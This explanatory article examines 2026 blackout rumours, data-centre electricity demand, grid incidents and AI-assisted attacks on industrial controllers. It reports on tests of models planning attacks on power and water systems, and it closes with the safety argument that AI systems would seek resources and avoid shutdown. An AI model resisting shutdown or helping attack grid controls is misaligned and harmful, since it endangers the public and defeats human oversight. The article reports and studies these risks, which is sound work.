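Accounts that promote cryptocurrency have the clearest motive for spreading the rumour. One of them, Whale News Daily, told its followers on X that the "global internet and banking system will be shut down on November 17" and that their bank accounts would show a zero balance. It advised them to hold cryptocurrency "on a device that isn't connected to the internet ASAP". Other accounts urged people to withdraw their savings and convert them, according to Albeu's *How fears of a global blackout on November 17 took hold*.

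The advice to buy cryptocurrency makes little sense even if the prediction is true. An offline device can store the keys to it, but spending it requires a working network, and so does a shop's till. Anyone who already owns a cryptocurrency gains if frightened people buy it and the price rises. The posts show that motive clearly enough, but not how many people followed the advice or how much anyone made.

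In a doctored video, Trump seemed to announce a 90-day power cut, which made the rumour look official. Albeu reported that the video was altered footage of a real news conference on 9 November, and PolitiFact also found that it had been manipulated. Using a real event made the forgery easier, because the room, flags and date were already genuine. The fact-checks don't identify who made the video or why. The maker may have wanted to sell cryptocurrency, attract views or play a joke.

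Some people suspected foreign bots of spreading the rumour, but the evidence is weak. France 24 found short videos in French and Russian that repeated the cryptocurrency accounts' warnings, but a video in Russian can come from any Russian speaker, or from anyone with translation software. International Business Times' summary of the checks by PolitiFact, Snopes and France 24 mentions cryptocurrency accounts and misread European advice, but no foreign government. To establish a foreign campaign, investigators would need something like platform records showing where the accounts were run from, or hundreds of accounts posting identical text within seconds. Bots may well have passed the rumour on, but its spread can be explained without them.

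Shops also sold more. Bloomberg reported that customers at Costco, an American warehouse chain, were buying emergency supplies as the posts spread, though this isn't evidence that Costco was behind the rumour.

### Which fears had a basis

In the week of 12 November, a fault in one company's computers disrupted hospitals, courts and airports, so people who had feared this could happen were right. Fear of hackers was also reasonable. Politis mentions recent cyberattacks that had affected supermarket cooling systems in several European countries, so attackers had reached physical equipment and not only email. The advice to keep three days of food and water is sensible at any time.

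The fear of a worldwide power cut had no such basis. The largest blackout listed in *Apagões mundiais já aconteceram na história da humanidade?* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, hit India in July 2012. It spread through three connected grids and left more than 600 million people, roughly one in twelve worldwide, without power for almost two days, but it didn't affect other continents. The newspaper names only one known cause that could disturb grids on several continents at once, an extreme solar storm like the one that damaged telegraph equipment in 1859. Space agencies watch the sun and would warn grid operators of such a storm, but typically only a few days ahead at most, so nobody could have known in October that one would arrive on 17 November.

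There was even less evidence that an AI had escaped. The outages that believers took as signs of an escape have documented causes, except for a few known only from users' complaints. An AI that could black out the world would also have little need for a technician in Arkansas to force a router into place.

### New dates

Wilkins wrote on 18 November that believers would push back the date. By then some already had, and viral posts claimed that America would go dark in 15 days. The new date, 3 December, also came from the alert test. FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission had reserved it as a backup date, which they no longer needed because the test had gone ahead on 17 November.

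A separate rumour spread in Britain, where a Facebook post headed "Major Power Outage Across the UK" warned that large parts of the country would lose power from 4 p.m. on Thursday 19 November because of a "critical fault in the national grid". Other posts called it a "black sky event", a term for a very long and widespread blackout. The Journal (2026), an Irish news site, found posts predicting the loss of mobile networks, fuel, cash machines and running water. Some used hashtags about the "Great Reset", a World Economic Forum initiative from 2020 that conspiracy theorists treat as a plan for world control. None of the posts the site describes mention AI.

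This rumour drew on much the same kinds of material as the American one. On 22 October a British campaign had begun advising households to keep three days of supplies, and on 7 November the BBC had published an article about plans for a black sky event, including its own plan to stay on the air. Neither mentioned 19 November. National Grid, the company that runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, denied the claim on X three days before that date and asked people to report the post.

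The post also contradicted itself, which readers could have noticed without any knowledge of electricity. Engineers can announce maintenance for four o'clock on a Thursday, but not a critical fault, which cuts the power when it happens. The blackout did not happen on the 19th.

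## How much electricity AI uses and who decides

Data centres use more electricity every year, which gave people a better reason to connect AI with electricity than the November rumours, which no grid fault had prompted. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported by NS Energy. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA puts the total at 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and projects 950 for 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. A year earlier it had projected 945, so the investment boom has barely changed its forecast. It thinks shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections make much faster growth unlikely for now.

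Data centres also stream films and process card payments, so much of this electricity isn't used for AI. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, expects data centres designed for AI to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, and conventional ones to use 40 per cent more. If total consumption rises from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours over that period, these growth rates imply that AI centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is roughly a third of all data-centre use and half of one per cent of the world's electricity. By 2030 they would account for just over half of data-centre use. This estimate is rough because some AI work runs in conventional data centres.

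Data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a review of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report, so AI is not taking the world's electricity supply. In the United States, though, the agency expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth.

### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

Terawatt-hours measure the total energy that equipment uses over a period, while gigawatts measure power, the rate at which it uses that energy. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. The 485 terawatt-hours used in 2025 therefore correspond to a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts.

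Data centres seldom draw their maximum power all year. Operators fill the buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. A figure in gigawatts may describe what a site could draw, what it draws on average, or only what its developer has asked for, and one of these can be several times as large as another.

### Ninety gigawatts "to keep AI fed"

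In 2025, before telling his listeners about the o3 shutdown test, Glenn Beck said on The Glenn Beck Program that America needed 90 gigawatts of new power within three to five years "to keep AI fed". He said this was equal to "90 nuclear power plants". The 90-gigawatt figure came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

Schmidt testified to a committee of the House of Representatives on 9 April. In the version Iyer (2025) published in *Transcript*, he said data centres would need 29 more gigawatts by 2027 and another 67 by 2030, a total of 96. He called this one of the estimates he thought most likely but didn't name its source. His *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) contains no national total, only a remark that companies were discussing single sites of up to 10 gigawatts. On 11 April, at the TED conference in Vancouver, he rounded the number to 90 and attributed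 it to "one calculation", according to an unofficial transcript on Coconote. Fortune (2025) reported that by July he was saying 92.

Beck repeated the number correctly and made clear that it was for America alone. But he presented one of several calculations as a settled need. Schmidt mentioned nuclear plants only to show how much power this was, since he had told Congress that it would probably come mostly from natural gas and renewables.

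Schmidt's figure is high but not absurd. Data centres with 96 gigawatts of capacity, running at half of it on average, would use about 420 terawatt-hours a year. In the IEA's central forecast, annual use by data centres worldwide grows by 465 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research centre, estimated that the country's data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. Adding Schmidt's 420 to the 2023 figure gives 596, slightly above the top of that range. R&D World reported that a former deputy energy secretary, citing the laboratory, told the same hearing that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use up to 12 per cent in 2028.

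According to the transcript, Schmidt also told the committee that many people expected the industry's share to go "from 3% to 99% of total generation". His own figures in gigawatts contradict this. Another witness, from the chip maker Micron, cited an estimate that all American demand might grow by 128 gigawatts, or a little over 15 per cent, in five years. On that scale, 96 gigawatts would be about 11 per cent of existing demand. Schmidt may have meant to say 9 per cent, since Latitude Media reported forecasts of 9 to 12 per cent from another congressional hearing. The news site Dataconomy accepted the 99 per cent figure, and Gülen's *Eric Schmidt says AI could eat 99% of the world’s energy* (2025) expanded the claim to all the world's energy, although Schmidt was speaking only about electricity from American power plants.

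### Where the strain is

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can account for a large share of demand in a single region. Nearly half of America's data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters, according to the IEA. A local congressman told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that data centres in central Ohio will need 5,000 megawatts by 2030, based on signed contracts alone. Developers can build a data centre faster than a utility can obtain a large transformer, which takes two to three years, or a gas turbine, which takes about five.

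The result is a queue for grid connections. By August 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand in Texas, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026) in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. If every data centre in the queue opened and ran at full power, they would use about four times as much electricity as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

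Most of these projects won't open. Applying costs little compared with building, and a developer may apply in several places for one project. Texas has tried to discourage such applications by requiring a financial guarantee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, before including a project in its first group study. In September the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), conditionally put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier for that study and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The problem remains serious even without the excluded projects, because 66.4 gigawatts is almost three-quarters of the record peak.

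Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a site without the grid as backup needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand.

### Three dips in a minute

Large data centres can also disrupt the grid by disconnecting from it. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges into the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's large grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

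Many faults on overhead lines are brief, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so circuit breakers automatically try to reconnect the line. This fault was permanent, and each attempt to reconnect caused another fault. Within 82 seconds, the voltage nearby fell six times to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

Data centres have batteries to cover such dips, and usually return to the grid at once. But many of the sites also had a control that counted the dips. After three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, so these sites left the grid together and stayed off it for hours. They accounted for about 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand lost.

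Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but they had not planned for losing this much demand at once. Supply exceeded demand, so the frequency rose to 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose too, and operators had to switch off equipment that boosts it. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level. Power Magazine observed that a data centre's own records would not show any of this as a problem, because the centre's protection had worked.

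A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. That morning a line failed in the same part of Virginia, and data centres cut their demand by 2,970 megawatts. The drop raised the voltage, which made other data centres disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The second wave is worrying because a similar cascade among power plants brought down Spain's grid in 2025.

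NERC set up a task force in August 2024 and later issued recommendations on how utilities should study and connect large customers, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centres and similar customers by 31 December. These standards will not yet specify how large a dip a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects, a rule PJM expects in 2027.

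### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection, and to approve no more until they had finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists the details he requested, including each project's owners, tax breaks, water use and power demand. ERCOT postponed its first group study and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on. The order did not apply to projects that generate all their own power or to those in the roughly 50 counties that ERCOT doesn't serve.

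In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. That second pause ended in mid-November, and a widely shared story then claimed that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects. The claim was half right at best, because the 1,800 were requests in the queue, and as of 28 November National Law Review had found no notice or order ending the pause on grid connections.

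Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium of her own. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission on the 17th.

### Household bills

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 terawatt-hours. If serving it costs an extra $100 million a year, the average price falls to 9.2 cents, because the data centre helps pay for the existing lines and plants. If serving it costs an extra $400 million, the average rises to 11.7 cents, unless the utility charges the data centre for the difference.

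Economists disagree about which case is more common. Kauf compared American states and countries in Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024, and found that growing demand did not necessarily go with higher prices. Economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less in American states where demand grew. But economist Joseph Bowring's firm, which monitors PJM's markets, calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction PJM held to pay power plants for being available in 2025–26.

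These findings are compatible. The comparison of states ends in 2024, before that auction affected bills, and covers years when many grids had spare capacity. Cause and effect may also be partly reversed, since companies prefer to build where electricity is cheap. And a state's average price can fall while households pay more, if large customers get better terms. There is strong evidence that data centres have raised costs in PJM's region, but it doesn't support blaming them for every higher bill in the country.

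The IEA says governments and regulators can decide who pays. Texas regulators are considering a standard contract that would require a data centre to pay the full cost of its own connection and a minimum bill based on the demand it had reserved. Without the minimum, a company that reserves a gigawatt and uses half of it could leave other customers paying for the rest.

### Who makes the decisions

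People make the decisions about AI's electricity use, although phrases such as "to keep AI fed" and "AI could eat 99%" suggest that AI takes the power for itself. In Texas, companies applied for the connections, and the governor stopped them with a letter. In Virginia, engineers chose the setting that disconnected data centres from the grid after three voltage dips, and regulators had not yet made a rule against it. Some safety researchers expect that a sufficiently capable AI might seek resources such as electricity for itself, but companies would order the same power for machines with no aims.

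*Are You Afraid of the Dark?* (Dissent in Bloom, 2026) at least asks who profits when Washington speeds up nuclear power for data centres, a question that contracts and company accounts could help to answer. The evidence is weaker for its subtitle's claim that the AI industry is "banking on blackout fears". The newsletter points out that a long magazine article about grid sabotage appeared in the same summer as storms and cyberattacks, but the coincidence doesn't show that anyone in the industry arranged it.

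Better evidence exists about who wants the electricity, but much of it is confidential. ERCOT asked more than 250 questions in its audit and received replies for 95 per cent of the projects. It also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual energy and water use. By the morning of 3 December, six had indicated that they were willing.

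## AI-assisted attacks on power grids

Hackers have cut off the public's electricity at least three times, all in Ukraine, and nobody has shown that AI played a part in any of those attacks. Searches of news coverage, government alerts and research up to 4 December 2026 found no confirmed blackout caused by an AI system acting without permission or by attackers using AI. Those searches could have missed a small outage or one that a utility did not disclose.

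### Attacks without AI

The December 2015 attack on three regional electricity companies in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. The hackers also damaged control equipment, so the companies had to run parts of their networks by hand for months.

In December 2016 hackers disabled a substation near Kyiv that was supplying about a fifth of the city's electricity at that time of night. Power returned in a little over an hour. In an earlier attack, in 2015, people had operated the breakers by remote control, but this time the attackers' software sent the commands. Dragos, an American industrial security firm, later concluded that the software was also meant to disable protective relays, which could have led to lasting damage, but that a mistake in the software prevented this. The same hackers, a Russian military group, briefly cut power again in October 2022 during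 a wave of missile strikes, according to the security firm Mandiant. Missiles and drones have cut off far more of Ukraine's electricity than hackers have.

Hackers attacked Poland's energy system on 29 and 30 December 2025. Their targets included two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and systems for managing wind and solar power. Operators lost contact with some of the wind and solar sites, but these kept generating and no customers lost power. According to SecurityBrief US, Dragos sees the attack as a sign that attackers are expanding beyond the main transmission network to the many small generators around it. Small solar sites rarely have their own security staff, but an attacker would have to compromise a great many of them to affect as much generation as one large power station provides.

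Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, has never caused a known blackout. In February 2024 the agencies said it had kept access to some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. The group's targets include water, energy, transport and communications, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru, which summarised an Axios article. Counting blackouts can't measure this kind of threat, because outsiders can't tell whether intruders are waiting for a war or don't know how to cause a blackout.

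The largest loss of generation in this record came from a physical attack, not hacking. Around the start of September 2026, attackers short-circuited high-voltage lines at a substation in Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, and one generating unit shut down. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). Grid operators in continental Europe keep enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. The wider supply still stayed stable, perhaps because the units were not all running at full power. When Machine published its article, investigators didn't know who was responsible or whether the two attacks were connected.

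### What AI has changed

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned owners of industrial equipment about hackers using AI to write their tools. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerns programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and operate machinery such as pumps and valves. The agencies don't name the hackers, who looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. The hackers then used AI-written programs, disguised as monitoring tools, to read the controllers' memory and in some cases change it.

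The agencies call this "an active threat", but they describe the activity as reconnaissance and preparation. They think the hackers are practising on particular models of controller so they can cause disruption later. The agencies warn that machinery could be damaged and accidents could happen, but they report no power cut. They also think AI has dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such programs. The weaknesses are familiar, such as outdated software and factory-set passwords, and so are most of the recommended defences, which include updating the controllers, restricting access to them and taking them off the internet.

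Specialists gave a similar account to Sabin (2026) in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. They said hackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could attack one, and AI shortens that study. They also said AI isn't fundamentally changing how hackers break in, which is a much milder claim than the article's headline.

Two attacks that summer did affect physical equipment. In July a small British power plant shut down for four days after a hack that officials linked to Iran. The government said the wider energy system was never at risk. Hackers also disrupted water utilities in a dozen American states, where some towns lost water pressure and operators temporarily couldn't monitor their systems. American officials said the AI-written programs targeted a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks. Nobody has published evidence that the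 hackers used AI against the British plant. As of late August, the public didn't know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached.

The FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 warns of ARTEX, a free program that directs several AI agents to break into computer systems. Criminals and other attackers had used it since August "to automate multiple phases of cyber intrusions at machine speed", according to the alert as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator rights in under three hours. The program's creator said he had meant it for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

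The FBI lists energy as one of ten targeted industries, but the incidents described in the press involved bank customers' personal data and cloud backups, and none involved power-grid controls. Press reports differ on the scale of the backup case. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attackers could access more than 2,250 organisations' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* gives the same number for attempted sign-ins, which may not have succeeded.

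### Tests on industrial systems

Laboratory tests give a better idea than real attacks of what AI can do against industrial equipment, because attackers' methods are usually unknown. In the widest comparison, reported by Sabin (2026) in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, the cybersecurity company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about a possible target, and asked it to work out the steps to reach the objective.

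Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered advanced succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, the best foreign model succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent.

A plan that satisfies a researcher may still fail when a piece of equipment doesn't match its description. The models also received information that a real attacker would have to gather. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup and thinks better supporting software would have raised the scores. The company sells security to the operators it is warning. It also hasn't named the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

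*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how well seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could attack two simulated networks. One was a company network that took 32 steps to compromise, and the other was an industrial control system that took seven. Each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. The industrial system was much harder, and even the newest models completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so the scores are more useful for comparing office networks with industrial ones than for measuring what AI can do now.

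In a third test, researchers from the security firm Forescout worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a real controller. Cybersecurity Dive reported that getting the attack code running took eight hours, and that the researchers had to steer the model away from several dead ends. The model then produced two working versions in 12 minutes, but it broke the controller when it tried to improve on them.

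A broken controller may be good enough for someone who only wants to stop a machine, even though it is useless for controlling the machine precisely. The test also shows how much an expert still contributed. The August warning is about less experienced hackers, who may not recognise when the model suggests an approach that won't work.

### Why a break-in is not yet a blackout

An intruder in a utility's operational technology still has to know what the equipment does. Substations differ in age, manufacturer and settings, so a command that opens a breaker at one may do nothing at another. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge as the main obstacle to physical damage. It also reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that the obstacle may shrink, because industrial firms now describe their technical problems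 to public AI models and someone could eventually use the accumulated knowledge against them. This prediction depends on what the AI companies keep and what their models will reveal.

An intruder who opens a breaker can disconnect a line, but operators already plan for the loss of one line. Protective relays also work without the control room, so an overloaded line still disconnects before it burns out, though this can set off a cascade of outages. But modern relays are small computers, and the software used in the Kyiv attack partly targeted them.

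Human operators also protect the grid. Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which hackers could not prevent remotely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and as a means of recovery. A utility that has automated most of its substations may have too few vehicles or too few people who still know how to operate the breakers by hand.

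The separate grids described earlier limit how far a failure can spread. When a whole region loses power, operators follow a restart plan. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and controls during startup, so the plan begins with a few that don't, often hydroelectric stations or those with their own diesel generators. Operators use them to energise a line to a larger station, start it, and reconnect customers a little at a time, so that supply and demand stay in balance. They build up several separate powered areas this way and then join them. Spain restarted its grid like this in less than a day in April 2025. A restart would take much longer if attackers still had access to the control systems and kept undoing the work.

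Researchers disagree about how much disturbance a grid can absorb. Carnegie Mellon University describes one dispute about attacks in which hackers switch on large numbers of household appliances at once. The original study found that a 2 per cent jump in demand could cause a blackout, while later work found only a minimal effect at 10 per cent. When the university's researchers asked 18 specialists in grid security about four kinds of attack, the answers on both likelihood and impact varied widely. The evidence doesn't support confident claims about how large an attack would have to be, including reassuring ones.

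### Why specialists still worry

The defences that saved Ukraine and Poland may weaken. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, told McDonnell (2026) that the country was giving its adversaries more to attack as it expanded the grid to supply AI. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that utilities may give control-room tasks to AI systems, which attackers can often manipulate. Operators may also be slower to take back a task they have handed to software.

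AI could also let attackers strike many places on the same day. When a hurricane hits Florida, repair crews arrive from states with good weather. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by the retired American special forces officer George Franco, points out that this help would run short if several regions needed it at once. He recommends fallback procedures that work without computers and local stocks of food, fuel and medicine. Water, hospitals and communications depend on electricity, so a long outage would soon cause emergencies in all three. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* expresses doubt that federal agencies are ready to coordinate a response.

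Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* predicts that small and medium-sized organisations will benefit most if they lack money and specialists, as many utilities do. But a power plant may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before it can repair its software, while a bank can often do so overnight. If AI helps attackers and defenders find weaknesses equally fast, those attacking a power plant will often gain more because they can act sooner.

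### A blackout for 100 million people

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), assumes a catastrophic AI-enabled attack that costs $100 billion and works backwards to the blackout that would be needed. Around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, at a cost of about $143 per person per day.

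The blackout would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. A rough calculation gives a similar result. In 2015, a cyberattack cut power to 225,000 Ukrainian customers for at most six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. With two or three people per customer, that is at least 4,000 times as much, and more if most of the Ukrainian customers got power back sooner.

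GovAI considered two ways to reach such a scale. Attackers could physically damage equipment that is hard to replace, or set off a cascade and then keep the grid from restarting. It found no single technical problem that AI would have to solve. The main difficulty in both cases is organisational, because the attackers would have to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

Suppose an attack needs 50 targets to fail together, and the attackers have a 90 per cent chance at each. If the chances are independent, all 50 attempts succeed only about one time in 200. At 99 per cent each, they succeed about 60 per cent of the time. AI could therefore make such an attack much more likely to succeed by modestly improving reliability at each site. Real attackers could also improve their odds by attacking more sites than they need, and a weakness shared by all 50 would make the chances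 far from independent. Defenders would reduce the attackers' odds by noticing the first few intrusions.

GovAI's summary discusses who might attempt such an attack but gives no probability for it. The most capable states may already have the means, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside a war, so it is unclear how much the risk would change with better AI. If AI enabled less skilled groups to carry out the attack, the same AI would probably pose more serious dangers elsewhere. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around it. An attack costing $10 billion looks easier to carry out and might be a more useful warning threshold.

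Other studies have modeled smaller and larger disasters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a leading state that wants to black out part of the American grid during a crisis without provoking certain retaliation. About a million customers, or perhaps 2.3 million people, lose power, compared with 100 million people in GovAI's scenario. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London imagined an attack on power stations in the north-eastern United States that left 93 million people without electricity. Its highest estimate of the losses was a trillion dollars, according to Insurance Journal. GovAI's blackout affects slightly more people but causes a tenth of those losses, so the cost of such an event is almost as uncertain as its likelihood.

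### Michael Snyder's version

In the autumn of 2026, Michael Snyder, an American who writes books about prophecy and the end times, told his newsletter readers that GovAI had warned in its study that one AI cyberattack "could cut off power to 100 million people" and do $100 billion of damage. The quoted words come from another article's description of the study. GovAI had written that an attack would have to cut off 100 million people to do that much damage, which is a requirement rather than a forecast of what one attack could do.

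The two sentences are easy to confuse, and the first mistake seems to have been in the other article. Saying that a shop would have to sell 100,000 cakes to earn a million pounds this year doesn't mean that it could sell that many. It may be a reason to think the shop will never earn a million pounds.

Snyder told his readers that one attack would not black out the whole country, that smaller attacks are more likely, and that the Polish attack failed to cause a blackout. He left out that the scenario is about 10,000 times worse than any real case, that the threat of retaliation restrains the states most able to attempt it, and that GovAI considers it a poor basis for special precautions. A reader could accept every number in the newsletter and still reach nearly the opposite of GovAI's conclusion.

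He also blames AI for attacks in which nobody has shown it played a role. He opens the newsletter with a "relentless wave of AI cyberattacks", and his first example is the failure of supermarket refrigerators across Europe. The news report he quotes mentions an apparent cyberattack but not AI. His account of the August warning to owners of industrial controllers is more accurate, but his opening paragraph suggests that an attack on such devices could black out much of the country in winter, which the agencies did not claim. The newsletter ends with an advertisement for his new book, *10 Prophetic Events That Are Coming Next*.

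### What the forecasts predict

In November 2026, the American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates reportedly said it was managing its money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically disruptive cyberattack within a year. The figure appeared in an Axios article on the views of more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity. The Russian outlets 72news.ru and Inc. Russia summarise it in the same way.

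Bridgewater's forecast could come true without a blackout, since an attack on banks, cloud computing or payments could also disrupt the economy. A fund that invests based on a forecast has a reason to take it seriously, but without a published definition of "disruptive", people may still disagree in late 2027 about whether the forecast came true.

Lloyd's gave its blackout scenario a much lower figure, a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, Fortune (2015) reported. Read as a yearly probability, that is 0.5 per cent, or about 5 per cent over ten years. Insurers often use 1 in 200 as a standard for the disasters they must be able to cover, so the figure may reflect that standard as much as the risk from hackers. It also predates both the Ukrainian attacks and current AI models. The 0.5 and 33 per cent figures describe different events, so the gap between them can't show how much AI has raised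 the danger.

The leaders in the Axios article expect frequent, increasingly disruptive attacks over the next year and a half, and they expect outages to start feeling like bad weather in 2027. In the mildest case, people would lose access to their bank for a day. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the leaders think that probably only a state could cut off a whole region, and that the damage might stay within one region because the country has thousands of separate power companies. Several of these leaders sell security or advice, including the head of the consultancy Booz Allen, who told people to take every possible precaution now.

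Studies also define "catastrophic" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant argues that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, the study's threshold for a catastrophe. That annual total covers many separate attacks, most of which the victims recover from, whereas GovAI's $100 billion figure is the cost of a single attack.

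Sceptics tend to accept that AI helps hackers but question how much this changes. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, while utilities still have the problems they had before, such as exposed equipment and systems they can't simply switch off. Machine makes a similar point about the German substations, where people did more damage to the power supply than any AI agent had. This is a fair description of the record so far but a weaker forecast, because the tests on industrial systems mostly measure abilities that attackers have had for months at most.

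AI may soon both carry out attacks and detect them. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, warned in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that people might trust AI's reports of attacks enough to "push the Big Red Button". This could happen without any blackout. It took seven weeks to establish the real cause of Spain's blackout, and a government with a confident but mistaken AI report might retaliate sooner than that.

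## What AI safety researchers mean by loss of control

People attack power grids for reasons such as war or money. If no person is behind the attack, a takeover story needs another reason for a machine to want power over people. In films, the reason is usually hatred or panic. AI safety researchers rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, some of which would bring an AI system into conflict with the people trying to correct it or shut it down.

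The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot cannot play while it is off, so if it chooses its actions by how much good chess they lead to, it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody has given it a wish to live. It also has a reason to seek more computing power, which would improve its play, and money to buy that computing power. By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that such a system will have unless its designers counteract them.

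In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five aims of this kind: staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Keeping the same goals is the least obvious. If engineers turned the chess robot into a draughts player, it would play less chess, which is a worse outcome judged by its current goal. Bostrom claimed only that these aims would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Most of them would be of little use, for example, to an AI whose goal was to delete itself at midnight.

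### Two doors

A small example shows how a preference for staying in operation could arise without anyone building it in. An agent has to choose between door A, which leads to one outcome, and door B, which leads to a choice of three. The value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent picks the door with the best outcome behind it. All four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so the agent picks door B three times in four.

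Most randomly chosen goals are better served by an AI continuing to run than by its being shut down, because running leaves more outcomes open. If shutdown led to one outcome and running could lead to any of 999 others, the share would be 999 in 1,000.

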